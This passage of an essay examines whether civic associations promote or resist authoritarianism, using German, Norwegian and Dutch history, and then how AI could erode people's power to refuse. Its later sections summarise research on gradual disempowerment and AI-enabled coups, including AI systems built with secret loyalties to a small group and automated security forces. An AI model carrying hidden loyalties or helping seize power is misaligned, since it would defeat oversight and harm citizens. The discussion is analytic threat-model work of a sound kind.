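More importantly, nobody in these trials was trying to recruit the participants into an anti-democratic movement. If clubs amplify whatever ideas are present, a trial without such a recruiter will miss the danger. It might correctly show that a new football club made people friendlier, but those friendships could later make them more willing to listen to a friend who recruits for such a movement. The trial will also miss any protection that appears only when members object to a recruiter. Mousa asks whether local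 ties can survive "prejudicial rhetoric by political entrepreneurs."

The studies' length and scale are also problems. Mousa followed her players for six months, while the Nazi party took eight years to reach power after its refounding. Her 42 teams were too few to create the city-wide networks that Varshney credited with keeping the peace in Calicut. The Sierra Leone study lasted long enough, but each of its committees served a single village, with about 300 residents on average.

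### A better test

A more useful trial would take place in a country where an anti-democratic party is already recruiting, since researchers could not ethically introduce one. If a government planned to pay for halls, equipment and organisers so that people in 100 towns could start clubs, it could choose 50 of them by lottery to receive the money now and fund the other 50 eight years later, after at least one and probably two national elections. If that wait is politically impossible, about a dozen towns, chosen at random, could start each year, and researchers could compare them with the towns still waiting.

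The government would have to spend heavily in each town to add enough clubs for a trial to detect their effect. In September 1930, the Nazi vote was about 1.4 percentage points higher in towns with one standard deviation more clubs. Even if clubs caused that whole difference, a small increase in clubs would have an effect too small for a trial of 100 towns to detect. The table shows how many towns a trial would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. It assumes that the party's vote share has a standard deviation of 6 points between towns and that earlier elections predict 80 percent of this variation.

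| Increase in the number of clubs | Expected change in the party's vote | Towns needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 points | About 4,400 |
| 50% | 1.1 points | About 175 |
| 100% | 2.3 points | About 44 |

Researchers would therefore learn more from doubling the clubs in a few dozen towns than from adding a few clubs in a thousand towns. The same numbers would apply if clubs lowered the party's vote by as much as they seem to have raised it in Germany.

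Votes alone would not explain how any effect came about, so researchers should also collect other information every year.

| What to record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| New members of every party, and their clubs | Whether clubs help all parties or one in particular |
| When club officers joined the club and when they joined a party | Whether they are converts or infiltrators |
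| Whether the same residents would accept cancelled elections or unequal rights | Whether opposition to democracy changes, as distinct from populism |
| Whether clubs rent their halls to the party or expel minorities | Whether members refuse together under pressure |

Researchers should also interview people who join no clubs, because members may influence their families and neighbours. In some of the funded towns, chosen by lottery, the money could go only to clubs that recruit across a local divide, such as class or religion. This would test whether mixed membership protects people, but it would require more towns because each comparison would use only some of them.

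The trial could also strengthen the party it is meant to study. The researchers and the government should therefore agree in advance to stop the funding if the party's membership grows much faster in the funded towns than in towns still waiting for funding.

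## Associations that resisted authoritarian takeovers, and what AI could change

Researchers cannot run experiments on coups, so the evidence on whether associations can stop them comes from history. Germany's trade unions provide examples of both success and failure. Their general strike in March 1920 helped bring down a military coup within a week, but they did not strike in July 1932 when the national government deposed the government of Prussia.

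### The Kapp Putsch

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to cut its army, and in early 1920 the government ordered a Freikorps brigade under Hermann Ehrhardt to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz rejected the order. On 13 March the brigade marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, as chancellor. Most army commanders refused to fire on fellow soldiers, so the elected government fled, eventually to Stuttgart.

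A call for a general strike went out in the names of the Social Democratic ministers, and the unions organised the strike. The main union federation had almost 7.9 million members, and by common estimates up to 12 million people stopped work. Berlin lost its trams, gas and electricity. Senior civil servants refused to take Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to pay out money on his signature. He gave up on 17 March, and the coup ended the next day.

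The strikers made the capital almost impossible to live in. Officials refused to cooperate with Kapp, so he held the government buildings but could not govern. The strike and the officials' refusal happened in the same five days, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Kapp had also prepared badly, and many generals were waiting to see who would win, so the same strike might have failed against a better-organised plot.

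The unions could bring Berlin to a halt because their members ran the trains and power stations. A choir that refused to perform could not have done that. The Kapp Putsch is therefore good evidence about unions and officials, but only weak evidence about clubs in general.

The coup failed, but in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, the strike against it turned into an uprising by 50,000 to 80,000 armed workers. The government put down the uprising with troops and Freikorps, some of whom had just supported the coup, and they killed more than 1,000 rebels. Most of the people behind the coup later received an amnesty.

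### Why the unions did not strike in 1932

When Papen deposed the Prussian government on 20 July 1932, many people on the left expected another general strike. The unions, the Social Democrats, the workers' sports clubs and a large league of republican veterans had formed an alliance called the Iron Front to defend the republic. Some of its members waited for an order to act, but their leaders never gave one.

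By 1932, unemployment had made a strike much harder. The union federation had lost about half of its 1920 membership, and more than two in five of the remaining members were out of work. An employer would have struggled to replace a striking railwayman in 1920, but with over five million registered unemployed in 1932, a striker risked losing his job for good.

The left was also divided. The Communists called the Social Democrats "social fascists" and had backed the Stahlhelm's 1931 referendum to dissolve the Prussian parliament. They did call for a general strike on 20 July, but few workers responded, and the Social Democrats had little reason to trust the Communists.

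Papen also had legal cover that Kapp had lacked, because he was already chancellor and acting under a presidential decree. Officials could disobey Kapp by following the lawful government, but to disobey Papen they would have had to decide for themselves that a presidential decree was unlawful. The Prussian ministers had lost their majority in April, when the Nazis and Communists together won 219 of the 423 seats, and were governing only as caretakers. They chose to challenge Papen in court, and in October they won a partial victory that did not return them to power.

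Finally, the leaders feared a civil war that they expected to lose. The army was ready to enforce the decree, the stormtroopers would probably have joined in, and a strike in the Ruhr had already turned into a battle. A national election was also only eleven days away, and many Social Democrats hoped to respond to Papen at the polls.

| | March 1920 | July 1932 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the main union federation | 7.9 million | About half as many |
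| Replacements for strikers | Hard to find | Over five million unemployed |
| Legal basis of the takeover | None | A presidential decree |
| The army | Mostly stood aside | Ready to enforce the decree |

The two years differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference decided the outcome. Historians still disagree about whether a strike in 1932 could have worked. Even a failed strike might have made the Nazis' later takeover harder, or it might have given Papen an excuse to ban the unions.

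After Hitler became chancellor, the leaders of the German union federation held back from resistance and distanced themselves from the Social Democrats, hoping to keep their organisation alive. Stormtroopers still occupied its offices on 2 May 1933. A large association has buildings, funds and staff to protect, which can make its leaders more cautious than its members.

### Norway's teachers

Germany invaded Norway in April 1940, and the occupation authorities soon banned every political organisation except Nasjonal Samling, the fascist party led by Vidkun Quisling. The party had very little popular support, and real power lay with Hitler's commissioner, according to *With fascism on the doorstep*, a history of the Nobel Institution during the occupation. After Quisling became minister-president in February 1942, he ordered teachers to join a Nazi teachers' organisation and children to join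 a Nazi youth movement.

About 12,000 of Norway's 14,000 teachers, or 86 percent, protested openly, according to the Barents Observer's *70 years anniversary for teachers’ resistance*. Time magazine put the share who refused to join at about 98 percent. Quisling closed the schools for a month and then let the Gestapo make arrests. Most accounts put the number arrested at 1,000 to 1,100, or about one teacher in thirteen, but the Zinn Education Project's *March 15, 1942* gives more than 1,300. The authorities sent about 500 of those arrested to forced labour near Kirkenes, in the Arctic. At least one teacher died, according to the Norwegian university NTNU.

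The organisers coordinated the refusal by sending messengers around the country with notes written in invisible ink or hidden in matchboxes. The Global Nonviolent Action Database records that underground groups kept paying the imprisoned teachers' salaries, so their families did not depend on the government the teachers were defying. When a train took prisoners north, students and farmers gathered along the tracks to sing and offer food.

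Quisling could not run the schools with the teachers who remained, and he had no supply of fascist teachers to replace the others. *Release in Norway* (Gisborne Herald, August 1942) carried a report from Stockholm that most of 700 arrested teachers were free and back at work without having declared loyalty to Quisling. The correspondent thought the German military had probably pressed for their release because it feared an Allied invasion and did not want unrest as well. If so, the teachers succeeded partly because of the war.

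### Athletes and actors

Norwegian sports clubs offer a closer comparison with the German gymnastics clubs. When the occupation authorities set up a Nazi-run sports federation, many clubs boycotted official competition. In the spring of 1941, the members of IK Start, a football club in Kristiansand, voted 66 to 3 against the new system. The authorities then charged the chairman and secretary with obstructing sport, but the club's lawyers got the case withdrawn (Kristoffersen et al., 2025, *IK Start and sports during World War II*). Start played only three matches during the boycott, all illegal.

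This is a clear example of members of an ordinary football club refusing together. But the account comes from Start itself, and clubs that gave in have less reason to publish their wartime minutes. The athletes also had less power than the teachers. By staying away, they left the 1943 football championship with few spectators, which embarrassed the regime but did not stop it from governing.

Refusal was less successful in the theatre. Actors went on strike in May 1941, and theatre managers closed their theatres in support. According to Sceneweb's *Theatre in Norway during World War II, 1940-1945*, the conflict ended with the arrest of the National Theatre's board and managers and the appointment of a member of Quisling's party as its head. Audiences then boycotted the theatre. Quisling needed only one loyal manager to take formal control of a theatre, but he would have needed thousands of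 loyal teachers to run the schools.

### Churches that hid Jews

Some associations resisted without withholding anything the rulers needed. In *Protectors of Pluralism* (2019), the political scientist Robert Braun examined why some Jews in the Netherlands and Belgium found hiding places while others nearby did not. His earlier study of the Dutch case, *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide* (2016), used location data on about 93 percent of Dutch Jews.

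Jews who lived near a minority church were more likely to escape deportation. This was true of Catholic churches in mostly Protestant areas and Protestant churches in mostly Catholic areas, so neither faith was more protective in itself. Braun argues that members of a local minority sympathised more with another threatened group and had close networks that outsiders found hard to enter. A rescuer could ask a fellow parishioner for a bed or a ration card with less risk of being reported to the police.

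The pattern remained when Braun compared people within the same municipality to check whether minority churches were just more common in tolerant towns. His data also include churches that helped nobody, which makes his evidence stronger than a list of heroic congregations. But the protection was limited, and the Germans and their helpers murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands.

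These congregations relied on bonding ties. Those ties kept out informers in 1943, but they could equally have hidden a terrorist cell, so the members' beliefs mattered too.

### What the successes shared, and what histories leave out

The German strikers and the Norwegian teachers shared three advantages. Their rulers could not easily replace them, they had organisations or messengers to coordinate a refusal, and they could point to a lawful government they still served, in Stuttgart in 1920 and in exile in London from 1940. The Dutch congregations had only the second advantage and depended on secrecy instead.

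These cases are famous partly because they succeeded, which makes refusal look more effective than it is. Suppose a dictator pressures 200 associations. Of these, 150 give in and 50 refuse, and ten of the refusals succeed. Historians later write about nine of the successes but only four of the failures. Readers then know of 13 refusals, 69 percent of which succeeded, when the true success rate is 20 percent. They also hear little about the 150 associations that gave in.

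Strong associations do not always refuse to cooperate with an occupier. Denmark had some of the strongest associations in interwar Europe, and its sports organisers at first kept some distance from the German occupiers. But *Dansk idræt under hagekorsets tegn* ("Danish sport under the sign of the swastika") finds that they resumed matches with Germany to maintain the range and quality of Danish sport, and that these matches gave the occupiers useful propaganda.

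*The Rings and the Swastika* (2019) finds both boycotts and participation among sports organisations during the war, and adds that sport "still came out seemingly unstained." If clubs that cooperated faced few consequences afterwards, their members had little reason to record what they had done. The failures of the German clubs that the Nazis took over in 1933 are better known, but historians have studied them largely because of what Germany did next.

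A fair estimate would need a list of every association that came under pressure, including those that gave in quietly. Comparisons of interwar countries come closer because they include democracies that fell, but they measure whether democracies survived rather than whether associations refused orders.

### How AI could reduce the need for people

Kapp failed because people he depended on refused to work for him. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could slowly remove this kind of dependence. Disempowerment here means ordinary people losing their influence over the institutions that govern their lives. In their account, companies, governments and individuals would hand over more work and decisions to AI because it was cheaper or better, and those who held back would lose out to competitors. This could happen without a plot or a sudden leap in technology.

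Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions in line with human interests. People do it openly when they vote, strike or boycott. They also do it without trying, because economies and states have always needed human work and therefore had some reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly cooperative. The researchers think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

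About 60 percent of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent. Unions can therefore threaten to withhold work, and consumer groups to withhold spending. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage if employers can use AI instead of workers. If wages then fell, households would also have less to spend, so boycotts would hurt companies less.

States need citizens to pay taxes, work in government offices and serve in the police and army. Soldiers who come from the population may refuse to shoot or may let a rebellion succeed, which limits how badly a government can treat its people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken this check by automating much of the security forces and by helping governments predict and stop protests. They add that AI systems, if the government really controls them, would not build rival power bases or object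 to orders out of conviction, the way the Prussian and Norwegian officials sometimes did.

Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, are a partial precedent. They need less from their taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived mainly on taxes from AI companies might treat its citizens similarly.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture bears most directly on anti-democratic movements. Until now, even the most destructive ideology has needed enough living people to believe in it and pass it on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. They think AI systems could keep such an ideology going with much less human support. They also expect AI to find more persuasive versions of conspiracy theories and political stories faster than societies could learn to resist them.

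Help in one of these areas might cause problems in another. If AI took most jobs, the government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But the state would then have economic leverage over its citizens and would no longer depend on their taxes. The case of the Norwegian teachers suggests what this could mean for resistance, although Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss it. Underground groups could pay about a thousand salaries, but they could hardly have supported a whole country in which the state was the main source of income.

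All of this is a forecast based on plausible mechanisms rather than observed events. The argument is strongest about the direction of change, since a ruler who needs fewer people has less reason to listen to them. How far and how quickly this would go is much less certain.

### Coups with fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a related argument about deliberate seizures of power. Anyone seizing a state has always needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate. The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI could do much of these people's work, so that a small group, or even one person, could take over.

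"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" identifies three dangers. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that person rather than to the law. Developers could also build secret loyalties, which might be hard to find, into AI systems that seemed to serve everyone. And a few people could have sole access to the most powerful systems for planning, hacking or designing weapons, while everyone who might stop them had weaker ones.

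A military coup in the style of Lüttwitz is only one of the routes they describe. An elected leader could also use AI to remove checks on executive power step by step. This resembles Papen's route more than Kapp's, because the leader would already hold office and could claim to be acting legally. In 1932 the unions found it harder to resist Papen, who had a presidential decree, than they had found it to resist Kapp and the brigade that backed him, even though their members' work had not been automated.

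Kulveit and colleagues describe a drift that could happen even if nobody wanted it. That drift could make it easier to carry out the kind of deliberate coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. A country that had already automated its police for efficiency would have fewer officers who could refuse a plotter's orders.

### What this would mean for refusal

A simple calculation illustrates how AI could weaken the power to refuse. The calculation, like the conclusions about associations that follow from it, is an inference from these arguments and comes from neither work. Suppose a public service keeps running as long as it can do at least a share k of its normal work. AI does a share s of the work and people do the rest. The service stops only if the share of staff who refuse is greater than:

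(1 − k) / (1 − s)

If the service needs 70 percent of its normal work, the results are as follows.

| Share of work done by AI | Share of staff who must refuse |
|---|---|
| None | More than 30% |
| 25% | More than 40% |
| 50% | More than 60% |
| 70% or more | No refusal is large enough |

A refusal as large as Norway's, in which 86 percent of teachers took part, would still stop this service if AI did half of the work, but not once AI did about 65 percent. Workers' power to stop the service by refusing could therefore seem fairly secure for years and then disappear quite quickly, even if automation advanced steadily.

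The formula's weakest assumption is that all work is interchangeable. If AI did everything except one essential task, the people who did that task could still stop the service. The engineers who keep data centres and power lines running might even gain leverage for a while, like the leverage power workers had in 1920. An association of such workers would matter more than a much larger one whose members' jobs had been automated. But a government could find it easier to pay off or guard a few hundred engineers than 12 million strikers.

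AI surveillance could threaten associations that rely on secrecy, even in a country where people still do most of the work. The Dutch congregations did not need the occupiers to depend on them, so replacing workers with machines would not have weakened them, but better surveillance could have. If AI lets a state follow everyone's movements, purchases and messages, a family can no longer hide someone by relying on its neighbours' silence.

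### What it would mean for recruitment

The Nazi party needed many members to canvass, collect dues and run meetings. An anti-democratic party might need far fewer if AI could write and deliver its propaganda, manage its money and plan its campaigns. Clubs would then be less useful for recruiting. In that case, AI could weaken both the harmful role that associations played in Germany and the protective role they played in Norway.

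The harmful and protective effects of associations would not necessarily fade at the same time. In a democracy a party still has to win votes, and a trusted neighbour may persuade people when an advertisement cannot. Clubs could therefore keep helping an extreme party win office after unions and officials had lost much of their power to stop it from abolishing elections. A policy of rebuilding associations would fare worst in that situation.

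AI could also take over some of the persuasion that depends on trust, though so far this is only a possibility. Kulveit and colleagues note that a growing number of people describe AI systems as close friends, because these systems offer patience and affection many people do not get from others. A movement that influenced such a system could reach a lonely man at home without the gymnastics club. A version of mass-society theory would then apply again, because isolated people would become easy to reach.

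A smaller group can also keep its plans secret more easily. Suppose each person in a plot independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it.

| People in the plot | Chance that nobody exposes it |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Less than 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 100 | 90% |

Real plotters are not independent of one another, and a well-chosen inner circle would leak less than a random group. Still, much of the protection that democracies get from conscience comes from the number of people a takeover requires. When a plan needs thousands of people, some of them will probably object, and many of them also belong to churches, unions or clubs where they can tell someone. A plan that needs a hundred people and many machines involves fewer people who might object.

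### Replies

Pensioners are one reason to doubt that people lose power as soon as nobody needs their work. Most do little paid work, yet democratic governments treat them carefully because they vote and have strong organisations. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners still depend on working people to count the votes, sit on the courts and serve in the army. Both points seem right. Votes can protect people the economy does not need, but only while someone enforces the result.

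Norway also complicates the comparison with oil states. It became rich from oil in the 1970s and remained a democracy, probably in part because it already had elections, honest officials and strong unions. This suggests that the order of events matters, as Riley argued about fascism, and that associations built before the money arrives may last longer. But Norway's government has always needed its citizens' work and taxes, so full automation, which could remove that need, would be a much harder test.

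*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. Unions, voters and professional bodies might interrupt that progress while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that rules could slow the process but expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. A country that gave up the benefits of AI could fall behind one that did not, so national associations would also have to work across borders.

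AI systems might themselves refuse to help with a takeover. Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to ensure that these systems obey the law and will not help anyone stage a coup. They also want independent parties to check for secret loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the strongest systems. If this worked, an AI system in a ministry could refuse an unlawful order, as the officials did in 1920. This safeguard would help less against someone like Papen, whose decree looked lawful, and it would depend on whoever trained and tested the system.

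AI could also make associations stronger. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests, along with new tools for cooperation and collective bargaining. A tenants' association with no money for a lawyer could use AI to read a new housing law and organise a response within hours. But an anti-democratic party could use the same tools, so this argument has the same weakness as the older case for clubs.

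Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to strengthen human influence, but reviving clubs or unions is not among them. Bullock, Hammond and Krier give organised citizens a clearer role in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They build on Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", which holds that people stay free only where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. They argue that AI able to match people at most intellectual work could push a country out of the corridor in either direction, by giving the state too much control or by giving private groups enough power to ignore the state.

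If they are right, associations could help with the first danger but would not automatically help with the second. A union that restrains the police and a militia that defies them both strengthen society against the state. The framework therefore gives a reason to want organised citizens, but does not show which organisations would keep a country free.
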